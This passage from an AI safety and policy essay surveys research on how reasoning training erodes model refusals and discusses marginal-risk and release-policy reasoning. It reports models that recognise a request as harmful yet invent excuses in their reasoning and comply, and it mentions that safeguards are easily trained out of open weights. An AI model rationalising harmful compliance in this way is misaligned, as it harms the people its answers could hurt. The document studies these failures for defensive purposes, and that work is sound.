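In many of these cases, the model writes in its reasoning that the request is harmful, then makes up an excuse the user never gave, such as that the question is only hypothetical. Such excuses accounted for 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95 to 99% as unsafe, so they could still recognise harm.

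The proposed explanation is that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and the model's excuse then makes the request seem less harmful. Yong and Bach tested this in s1.1-7B, a model trained on 1,000 reasoning problems, by measuring one internal signal that tracks readiness to comply and another that tracks how harmful a request seems. After an excuse, the compliance signal rose by 3.1 on average and the harm signal fell by 2.9. Both barely moved when the model rewrote the same sentence without an excuse. Artificially strengthening the harm signal brought refusals back. This is good evidence that the excuses contribute to compliance, at least in one model.

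The 60 to 95% figure counts every answer that a judge model scored above 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, including mostly unhelpful answers with one useful detail. It is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model tries to help, but a poor measure of how much harm the help could do. Yong and Bach also fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which is short for models of this kind, and longer reasoning might lead to different answers.

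### What mathematics training does by itself

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves so they could compare the effects of different data. They trained eight open models on each of three mathematics datasets and tested them on 300 malicious requests in ten categories. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5.

The share of harmful answers rose by about 1 percentage point on average after training on either plain arithmetic or a set of mixed problems, and by about 5 points after training on school word problems with worked steps. With the word problems, the share rose by roughly 6 to 14 points in four models and changed by less than one point in the other four.

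As a control, Yan and colleagues trained the models on the same questions, but only to copy text from them. Harmful answers fell by 0.05 points, whereas they rose by 5.27 points after training with reasoning. Training on mathematics questions is therefore not enough by itself to cause this increase.

The style of the worked solutions mattered more. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite a set of longer solutions in two ways. One version added lazy habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other removed them. Training on the lazy version increased harmful answers in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on the cleaned version reduced them in five of the eight, by nearly 7 points in the best case, but increased them by 29 points in one model, Mixtral.

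These effects are much smaller than those Yong and Bach found. The stricter definition of harm probably explains part of the difference, and the lighter training may also explain part of it.

Reasoning training can make models refuse too little or too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On adversarial requests, the safety score was 80% for the chat models and 20% for distilled reasoning models. But in models trained to imitate worked solutions, refusals of harmless moral questions rose from 0.5% to 82.7%.

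### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The main evidence that reasoning training can leave refusals intact comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used five sets of harmful requests to test models before and after training. Training models to imitate worked solutions raised the rate of harmful answers by 24.75 points on average, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it by 3.2 points.

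Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. RLVR often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let $g$ be the chance that a type of response earns the reward, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training then multiplies the original probability of each type of response by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If $s$ is the chance that a response is safe, the average safety of the model's responses to a prompt changes by

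$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with both terms calculated under the original model. If safe responses are neither more nor less likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

That condition is plausible when the reward is for correct mathematics. But the formula treats every prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that improves an answer about algebra can also change the answer to a harmful request that the reward never covered, and the theory can't rule out this side effect.

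The average change of −3.2 points also offers limited reassurance, because the fall comes entirely from two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 requests in the largest test. RLVR reduced this to 52.6% in one model and 38.0% in the other. The three models that started from ordinary chat models, which refuse much more often, gave harmful answers slightly more often on that test after RLVR, by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

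The models with 32 billion parameters make the comparison clearer, because they all started from the same chat model. The last column again uses the largest test:

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 81.6% | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| RLVR | 82.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| Imitation (OpenThinker) | 93.2% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
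| Imitation (s1.1) | 91.6% | 53.3% | 50.3% |

RLVR preserved more refusals than imitation did, but it also improved the model very little, so these results don't show whether it would still preserve most refusals with a gain as large as OpenThinker's. Results from a smaller model are somewhat encouraging. RLVR raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its harmful answers on the same safety test rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%.

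OpenThinker and s1.1 have similar mathematics scores, but s1.1 gives harmful answers nearly twice as often. Greater ability can't explain this gap, so it must come from the data or the details of training. OpenThinker learned from about 114,000 examples and s1.1 from 1,000, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to conclude that size is the cause.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) also found little increase in harmful answers from another kind of reinforcement learning. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model practises on the test questions without seeing the answers and is rewarded for giving its most common answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on competition mathematics gave harmful answers to 21 to 25% of one set of harmful requests during 250 training steps, compared with 22% before.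 An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no upward trend either.

Yong and Bach's results fit this pattern less well, because two of the nine failures they list are models trained only with reinforcement learning. One started from a distilled model, so the earlier imitation may have caused its loss of refusals, but that explanation doesn't apply to the other. Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to preserve refusals better than imitation does, but not reliably.

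### Telling willingness from ability

A rise in harmful answers can mean that a model tries to help more often or that its help has improved. Let $w$ now be the share of harmful requests the model tries to fulfil, and $a$ the share of those attempts that succeed. The share of harmful requests it completes is

$$h = w \times a$$

Suppose a model attempts 20% of harmful requests and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so it completes 60 of every 1,000 requests. After reasoning training, it attempts 40% and still succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so it completes 120 of every 1,000. The number of completed requests has doubled although the model's ability is unchanged, so an evaluator who tested only ability would report no added risk.

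Training will usually change both the refusal rate and the success rate. Suppose it also raises the success rate to 45%, so the model completes 18% of harmful requests. A comparison model that gained the same ability from longer pre-training and kept its refusals intact would comply with 20% of requests and succeed at 45% of those, completing 9%. Of the twelve added percentage points, three are therefore shared risk and nine are distinct risk.

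In real models too, harmful answers can increase without a matching gain in ability. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model whose written reasoning users can switch off. It gave harmful answers 14.1% of the time with reasoning on and 7.4% with it off, while its mathematics accuracy was about 42% either way. The weights were identical in both settings, so the difference isn't an effect of training.

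Wu and colleagues, who questioned the reported gains from RLVR, found a parallel in harmless factual questions, where a chat model distilled for reasoning became much more willing to answer without knowing more. The original 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, and the distilled version left only 76. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.5%.

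To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs to measure the model's refusal rate and task ability before and after training, and do the same for an equally capable model trained another way. Refusals make ability harder to measure because a model that declines a task scores zero on it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using harmless tasks that need the same skills, or by training the refusals away first, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

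A single harmfulness score mixes willingness and ability. A model that reasons better may cross the judge's threshold for harm more often because its answers are more detailed, even if it refuses just as many requests. Reporting refusals and the quality of the remaining answers as different measures would separate the two.

### Repairing lost refusals

If reasoning training only suppresses refusals, developers should be able to restore them easily. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this. Disabling the parts of two distilled models most closely tied to reasoning made harmful answers less common, while disabling random parts did not. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar account, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts the internal route from a harmful request to a refusal.

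Li and colleagues then developed a repair called SafeReAct. It trains a small add-on so that the model processes harmful requests as the version with its reasoning parts disabled would, while leaving other requests alone. They compared it with training on SafeChain, a set of about 50,000 safe answers with written-out reasoning, which took more than ten times as much computation:

| Model | Harmful answers before | After SafeReAct | After SafeChain | School mathematics before | After SafeReAct | After SafeChain |
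|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 27% | 88% | 87% | 63% |
| DeepSeek distilled, Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 8% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 9% | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| DeepSeek distilled, Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 7% | 94% | 94% | 81% |

After SafeReAct, models also refused only 3 to 4% of harmless requests. OpenThinker gives the clearest support for the idea of hidden refusals because it started from a safety-trained model. Li and colleagues note that the DeepSeek models did not, so it is less clear how much refusal behavior there was to recover in them.

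Other repairs have had larger side effects. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary safety training cut the average reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the dataset. Rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own style reduced the loss, leaving accuracy at 42.3% and 48.7% on two of the datasets. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a distilled model refused 36% and 41% of such requests, compared with 1.6% for the original.

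Reinforcement learning may also restore a model's safety with less harm to its reasoning. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), safety training by imitation lowered a model's score on graduate-level science questions from 49.24 to 47.54, while reinforcement learning left it at 49.68 and gave the best safety results.

The easiest approach is to prevent the loss during reasoning training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. The 50 examples came from STAR-1. When researchers applied that dataset after the reasoning training instead, s1.1-7B lost 17 points of reasoning accuracy. The two experiments used different tests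 and perhaps different amounts of data, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

### How much lost refusals matter

Lost refusals make very little difference to a determined attacker with access to the weights, who can remove refusals directly. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a few adversarial examples was enough to make a safety-trained model highly responsive to harmful instructions. Training that weakens safety by accident also tends to do less damage than training meant to weaken it. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary training on school mathematics weakened safety substantially, but less than training on harmful examples did.

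The effect matters more for people who would not retrain a model themselves. Someone who downloads a reasoning model, or uses an app built on one, gets whatever refusals its developer left in place. Refusals probably stop some impulsive or unskilled users, who would have to learn how to get around them.

Most of the risk therefore comes from checkpoints that researchers publish straight after reasoning training. Companies can undo much of the damage with more safety training before release, and can also block harmful requests if they host the model themselves. Research groups often do neither, and may not know that their model has become more willing to help with harm. Kini and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the technical reports for the open reasoning models s1, s1.1 and DeepScaleR.

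How much harm such a checkpoint can do still depends on its ability. A 7-billion-parameter model that agrees to everything may offer little more than a web search, while the same loss of refusals in a much stronger open model would be more serious. Weaker refusals are also likely to add more risk in biology than in security, since gpt-oss refused OpenAI's questions about biological threats but not its security tests.

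## Whether a risk that would arise anyway still counts

If tests show that a training method adds no distinct risk, its developers may also argue that they aren't responsible for the risk it shares with general capability gains, because general progress would soon have produced the same capability without them.

This second step can be right, but it doesn't follow from the first. It needs its own evidence about substitutes and timing.

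### Replaceable acts and tiny acts

The philosopher Jonathan Glover observes in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that few people take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, yet it is hard to rebut for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary of the essay, gives the example of a chemist who turns down a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, which changes nothing if another chemist takes it. Glover accepts the consequentialist conclusion that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thinks that acts often make more difference than they seem to.

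A separate excuse is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example, 100 villagers each have a lunch of 100 beans, and each of 100 bandits takes one bean from every villager. No villager would miss one bean, but together the bandits take every lunch. Glover answers the excuse with his principle of divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch.

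Researchers who develop a training method can excuse it by saying that it is only slightly better than the last one, or that another group would have published it anyway. Divisibility is a good answer to the first excuse, which is about the size of the contribution. It doesn't answer the second, because if a substitute would replace any bandit who stayed home, staying home would save no beans.

If a research paper is withheld, a substitute rarely appears on the same day, and it may be worse or harder to use. Publishing can also change what other people do. Glover calls such effects spirals. For example, a political party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, so it loses more. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes without testing for misuse may make the next laboratory less inclined to test.

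### Six steps for assessing a training method

The usual way to make the replacement argument precise is to measure marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for doing this, which they adapted from computer security. The steps were meant for open-weight models, but they carry over to a training method with some changes:

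1. Identify the threat, including the harmful use, the likely actors and their resources. For a method, the actors are people who can run training, so "a group with eight chips and a set of security problems" is more useful than "malicious users".
2. Describe the existing risk. For a method, this is what the same actors could do with downloadable models and the best methods already public.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as software updates and rewards for reporting flaws. Account bans and monitoring don't help against people who train and run their own models.
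4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. For a method, the most direct evidence is the comparison described earlier, between the new method and the best existing one on security tasks.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including by using the method themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For a method, these include which stronger models people will later apply it to.

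The choice of baseline in the second step can greatly change the answer. For example, HIVE saves much less training time compared with GRESO, an earlier selection method, than compared with training without selection. If GRESO is as easy to use as HIVE, the comparison with GRESO gives a fairer estimate of what HIVE's publication added.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded only that those six studies could not establish an increase in risk by themselves, not that they were wrong. The same is true of the impact statements of the five groups discussed earlier, which did not include the evidence that the fourth step requires.

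Kapoor and colleagues also assessed automated vulnerability detection. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same tools on their own software. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk to be low.

They said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. The last assumption looks much weaker in 2026, now that models can build complete exploits and open models follow closed ones within months. A finding that a method's marginal risk is low can therefore go out of date while the method is still in use.

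The framework has other acknowledged limits. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it gives no rule for weighing the risks of a release against its benefits. But it does allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines, including what would have existed soon anyway. Using that baseline requires an estimate of how soon that would have been.

### What a few months are worth

The simplest estimate of the harm that a method adds by making a capability arrive earlier is

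$$\text{added harm} \approx h\,\Delta t - B$$

Here $h$ is the extra harm per month at the new capability level, $\Delta t$ is how many months sooner the method brings about that level, and $B$ is the harm that defenders prevent because they also have the method sooner.

Suppose a new level of attack skill causes $20 million of extra damage a month, and a training method makes that skill available three months earlier, adding $60 million of damage. If defenders use the method to prevent $25 million of it, the added harm is $35 million.

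If another group would have published an equivalent method two weeks later, the early damage falls to $10 million. The protection shrinks too, because defenders would also have had the other method by then. If it shrinks by the same proportion, the added harm is about $6 million.

"It would have happened anyway" is a claim about $\Delta t$. A short $\Delta t$ can make the added harm small, but only an immediate replacement makes it zero. If the damage were $1 billion a month, two weeks would add about $500 million. The added harm can also be negative, when defenders gain more from the early months than attackers do.

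For a method that makes training cheaper, one can estimate $\Delta t$ from the usual pace of progress. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months, which is again an invented figure. A method that saves a fraction $s$ of the cost is then worth

$$\Delta t = 8 \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

months of ordinary progress. A saving of 25% is worth about 3.3 months, and a saving of 90% about 27.

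These figures are upper limits, because they assume that nobody else would have found the same saving. If another group would have published the same idea two months later, a dangerous capability that was a year away would arrive no sooner, because everyone would have had the idea well before then. Only capabilities that were about to arrive would come sooner. Researchers who develop an easily replaced method therefore have less reason to worry about distant dangers than about what people could do with the method in the next few months.

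The formula is a rough simplification. Defenders are usually least prepared in the first months after a capability appears, so $h$ should be the damage in those months rather than a long-run average. The formula also assumes that everyone gets the capability on the same day, but some people would have waited far longer than others for a substitute.

### Who would have found a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats each group of actors separately. The idea goes back to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who listed the factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. According to Commey, these include whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb that knowledge and deploy a fix.

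In Commey's model, a laboratory decides whether to release a model that has both harmful and protective uses. If the laboratory withholds it, each actor looks for a substitute, for example by developing one, stealing one, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a competitor's release. An actor finds substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, so the chance of still having none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Release gives everyone access immediately. It therefore raises an actor's expected capability at time $t$ by

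$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $q$ is how useful the capability is to that actor. If $\lambda$ is 2, the average wait for a substitute is half a year, and release adds only about 14% of $q$ after one year.

Commey works through two cases at the one-year mark:

| Case | Actor | Usefulness $q$ | Substitution rate $\lambda$ | Capability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster | Attackers | 1 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
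| | Defenders | 1 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster but have more use for the capability | Attackers | 5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| | Defenders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

In the first case, release helps attackers 3.7 times as much as it helps defenders, because most defenders would have had a substitute by then without it. In the second case, attackers gain slightly more than defenders. They find substitutes four times as quickly, which should reduce their gain from release, but the capability is five times as useful to them.

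These attackers are sophisticated groups, such as state agencies and organised criminals, that can pursue a substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get and rarely find substitutes, so their $\lambda$ is close to zero and release gives them almost the full $q$. If their $\lambda$ were 0.05 per year, for example, their gain from release would still be 95% of $q$ after one year and 78% after five.

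Adding up the gain over all future time connects this model with the timing formula:

$$\int_0^\infty q\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{q}{\lambda}$$

The actor's average wait, $1/\lambda$, serves as $\Delta t$. The argument that somebody would have done it anyway is therefore strong when applied to a state agency that would have waited three months, but weak when applied to a lone criminal who would have waited years.

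A training method differs from a released model here because opportunistic attackers lack the computing power or the skill to train a strong model from a paper. For them, $q$ is near zero until somebody else trains one and publishes it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain for safeguards, in which a professional team removes them from a model and releases the result for ordinary users to download. When researchers publish a strong checkpoint along with their method, opportunistic attackers can use it without training a model themselves.

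Commey's numbers are illustrative and don't come from data. The baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. One could try to estimate the rate, $\lambda$, from the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones on security tasks in July 2026. If that lag were the average wait, $\lambda$ would be between 1.7 and 3, and release would add only 5 to 18% of $q$ after a year.

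But Commey warns against treating the gap between two release dates as the time an actor needs to get a working substitute. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but the company recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small attackers or defenders have.

Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the laboratory's control was best in 18% of them. This share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one. Results this sensitive to the assumptions can't settle whether to release a model. Commey's analysis is more useful for identifying the unstated assumptions in a claim of inevitability, such as who would have found a substitute and how long they would have taken.

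### When attackers and defenders gain together

Supporters of open publication often argue that general progress helps both attackers and defenders, so the effects should roughly cancel. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a game between an attacker and a defender, in which an AI laboratory decides when each side gets a new model.

The game lasts 48 weeks and involves up to three software flaws. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the defender's patch once it is public. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it, a figure based on industry data. A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds, but it doesn't make users install patches faster.

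Further assumptions keep the game solvable: both sides can see each other's progress, the attacker cares only about doing damage, and the laboratory releases one new model per game. Real defenders can't see attackers' progress, so the first assumption makes the defense look stronger than it would be in practice.

A simplified version, which ignores luck and the route through the patch, explains how an equal gain can hurt the defender. Suppose every step except shipping takes both sides the same time, and shipping takes a week:

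| Time per step | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Time with an exploit but no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 weeks | Week 50 | Week 76 | None before the game ends |
| 10 weeks | Week 20 | Week 31 | 11 weeks |
| 3 weeks | Week 6 | Week 10 | 4 weeks |

When attacker and defender both speed up from 25 weeks per step to 10, the defender is worse off because the attacker now finishes in time to do damage. A further speedup to 3 weeks helps the defender, because the patch follows sooner after the exploit. A shared gain is therefore most dangerous when it takes attackers from rarely succeeding to often succeeding.

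Landolt and colleagues then used more realistic success rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides moved from the oldest model to the newest, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which mostly reflects the damage suffered, improved slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, so the results don't show that shared progress left defenders worse off over the whole range.

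The capability gap between attacker and defender mattered much more than the progress they shared. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one generation behind, welfare rose to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26. This welfare gain was more than six times the gain from all the shared progress since GPT-4o.

The success rates are the weakest part of the study, because they are estimates from a panel of five security experts role-played by GPT-5.1. Although both sides used the same model, the panel's estimates rose proportionally more for building an exploit (from 0.04 to 0.26) than for writing a patch (from 0.09 to 0.31). On average, these rates put the defender's patch about five weeks ahead of the attacker's exploit with GPT-4o and three weeks behind it with Mythos Preview. Some of the extra attacks therefore come from the model improving more at attack than at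 defense.

Publishing a training method gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, so defenders gain no advantage. Researchers who publish one can't assume that its benefits to defenders cancel the harm, even if defenders adopt it as quickly as attackers do.

Giving defenders a head start should help, but only while attackers lack a substitute. For Mythos Preview, the best head start in the game was 24 weeks, though this depends on an assumed cost of delay. The game leaves out the possibility that attackers get an equally good model elsewhere in the meantime. Commey's model includes this possibility. At its baseline rates, a defender would have about a 58% chance of deploying protection within 24 weeks and before a sophisticated attacker found a substitute. If defenders are slow and attackers take three months on average to find a substitute, even a one-year head start works only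 11% of the time.

### Small steps from a moving baseline

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new method raises risk by 4% over the previous one, no single increase looks alarming, but after twenty methods the risk has more than doubled.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this problem to a frog not noticing that the water is getting hotter. It proposes deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes developers of open-weight models for comparing each release with their previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope".

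*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. AI developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

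Research on training methods is especially prone to this problem because it advances in small steps and researchers usually compare their work with the latest method. A forum essay, *Marginal risk is BS*, points out that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The problem is worse when there are many developers. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each has stayed within its own limit.

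A reader of the essay replied with an example in which any developer's project is very likely to end in disaster. With two such developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it only to 89.3%. The arithmetic is right, and it fairly corrects the idea that risk grows in proportion to the number of developers. But the example also shows that looking only at marginal risk can make a reckless act seem nearly harmless because the situation is already terrible.

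A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. If risk were measured against 2023, a minor paper published today would seem responsible for three years of other people's progress. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

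Using both baselines makes sense because they serve different purposes. Comparing with the best existing method estimates how much risk one paper added, while comparing with a fixed date shows whether the total risk has become intolerable. Anthropic now does something similar for its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's regular risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk.

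### When companies excuse themselves by their competitors

The replacement argument also appears in the safety policies of large AI companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

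In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a competitor. It promised to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce any adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can meet such conditions reliably, because they know too little about each other's models and safeguards. Even with perfect information, they argue, the total risk of misuse stays the same only under certain conditions:

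- Malicious users know about the competitor's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, especially for training methods. An attacker usually has to choose one model for a task, but can often combine several training methods in one run. One method might select the most useful problems, while another makes each update more effective. A new method that is only as good as an existing one can therefore add risk if the two work well together. To support a claim that their method adds little risk, authors would need to test it both against existing methods and in combination with them.

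Williams and colleagues also worry about a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. They compare AI with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Their asbestos example bears directly on the replacement argument. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. If the law accepted that defense, nobody would be responsible for the death, so some courts hold every owner liable. The example shows why a rule for a whole industry can't rest only on whether a single act makes things worse. That was the question Glover was asking, and the example doesn't refute him.

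Companies can correctly reply that a safeguard on one model achieves less when an equally capable model has none. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the revision of Anthropic's policy also writes that the company's commitments always allowed for the possibility that other developers wouldn't follow similar ones.

But without a limit on total risk, that reply can justify every lowering of safety standards. Few companies have clearly set such a limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

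These policies are still changing. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The clauses that Williams and colleagues criticised may no longer apply in the same form.

### When withholding delays the wrong people

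None of these objections proves that researchers should keep their methods secret. Suppose a state agency already has a training method as good as the one in an unpublished paper. Withholding the paper doesn't hinder the agency, but it may keep the method from a hospital's security team or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Commey shows that if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access.

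This advantage alone doesn't make publication the better choice, because opportunistic attackers may also gain. But they gain mostly indirectly from a training method, so the case for publishing one is stronger than the case for publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The case is strongest when large companies and capable attackers already have something equivalent, small defenders can afford to use the method, and the method is published without a powerful checkpoint. It is weakest when the method would let many new groups train a dangerous model before defenders had prepared.

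The answer also depends on who is making the decision. Suppose three groups independently discover the same improvement and publish it within a month. If any one group had not published, almost nothing would have changed, so each can accurately report a marginal risk near zero. Yet if all three had waited, the improvement might have arrived six months later. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem: many people's acts can be harmful together even though no individual's act seems to make a difference.

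A single research group can have a good reason to publish if it has evidence that someone else would have published the same work that month. This is a much worse reason for a conference that sets rules for thousands of papers, or a company that sets a policy for all its releases. Their decisions can affect all three groups at once, so the relevant delay for them is closer to six months than to one.

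## What responsible release asks of a method's developers

A group with a new training method can publish all or part of it, with or without a trained model, now or later. Most published guidance on release was written for models, so it helps with only some of these choices.

### Guidance written for models

The most detailed rules are the large developers' own safety policies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as if-then commitments. If a model's tested capability crosses a threshold in a field such as biology or offensive security, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance. Crossing a lower threshold might limit the model to verified customers, and crossing a higher one might keep it from the public altogether. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta also picks a reference class of comparable models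 for each frontier model and records how widely it plans to release the new one, from internal use to open weights.

These policies don't fit a method well, because a method has no capability score that could cross a threshold, and most of its effect may come from models that other people train later. The laws that Zhang lists, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, likewise place their disclosure and documentation duties on model developers. Researchers can still adopt two habits from these policies by deciding before testing which results would change the release, and by naming the existing methods against which they will judge their own.

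Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else who publishes weights. For those models, they want developers to act on weaker warning signs than for a closed model, because nobody can restrict the weights after release. The same reasoning applies to a paper, which nobody can restrict after publication either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context, and objects to treating openness as a goal in itself. That objection applies to academic groups too, since they probably publish everything mostly out of habit.

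The closest thing to a rule for researchers is the safeguards question in the NeurIPS checklist. It covers data and models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors who release them should include safeguards to control their use, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors for a best effort. The question doesn't mention code or algorithms.

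Another part of the checklist, however, calls for disclosure. NeurIPS lets authors keep their code private unless it is central to the contribution, but a paper whose main contribution is a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce that algorithm. Authors who want to publish at the conference can therefore withhold everything except the method itself.

### Paper, code, data and checkpoint

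Each thing that researchers release saves a would-be misuser a different kind of work, and allows different safeguards:

| Release | Work it saves | Possible safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Finding the idea | Delay, early notice to defenders | Skilled readers can rebuild the rest |
| Code | Implementation and debugging | Safety examples in the default settings, no ready-made harmful tasks | Users can change the settings |
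| Data | Collecting and checking problems | Access on request for sensitive problem sets | One leak makes the data public |
| Checkpoint | Computation and training skill | Refusal training, hosted access, filters, vetting of users | Once the weights are public, only the refusals go with them |

*LEAD*, which presents the method for shortening a model's reasoning, releases its code and checkpoints trained on mathematics. It answers "no" to the safeguards question because it adds no access restrictions or safeguards of its own. It advises anyone who deploys such a model to keep the base model's safeguards, since greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for harmful uses as well as beneficial ones.

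That answer is more candid than "not applicable", but the advice protects less than it seems to. Hosting services run filters and monitoring, so someone who downloads a checkpoint doesn't get them. Refusal behavior does come with the weights, but LEAD's main experiments started from DeepSeek distilled models, whose refusals were already weak.

Restricting these checkpoints would have achieved little either. Training the smaller model took about 30 hours on four data-centre chips, so anyone with similar hardware could use the published code to train their own. A restriction would stop only people who can't train a model, and a small mathematics model is of little use to them. The case for restriction is stronger when a checkpoint is close to the best downloadable model, because opportunistic attackers could use it without training anything.

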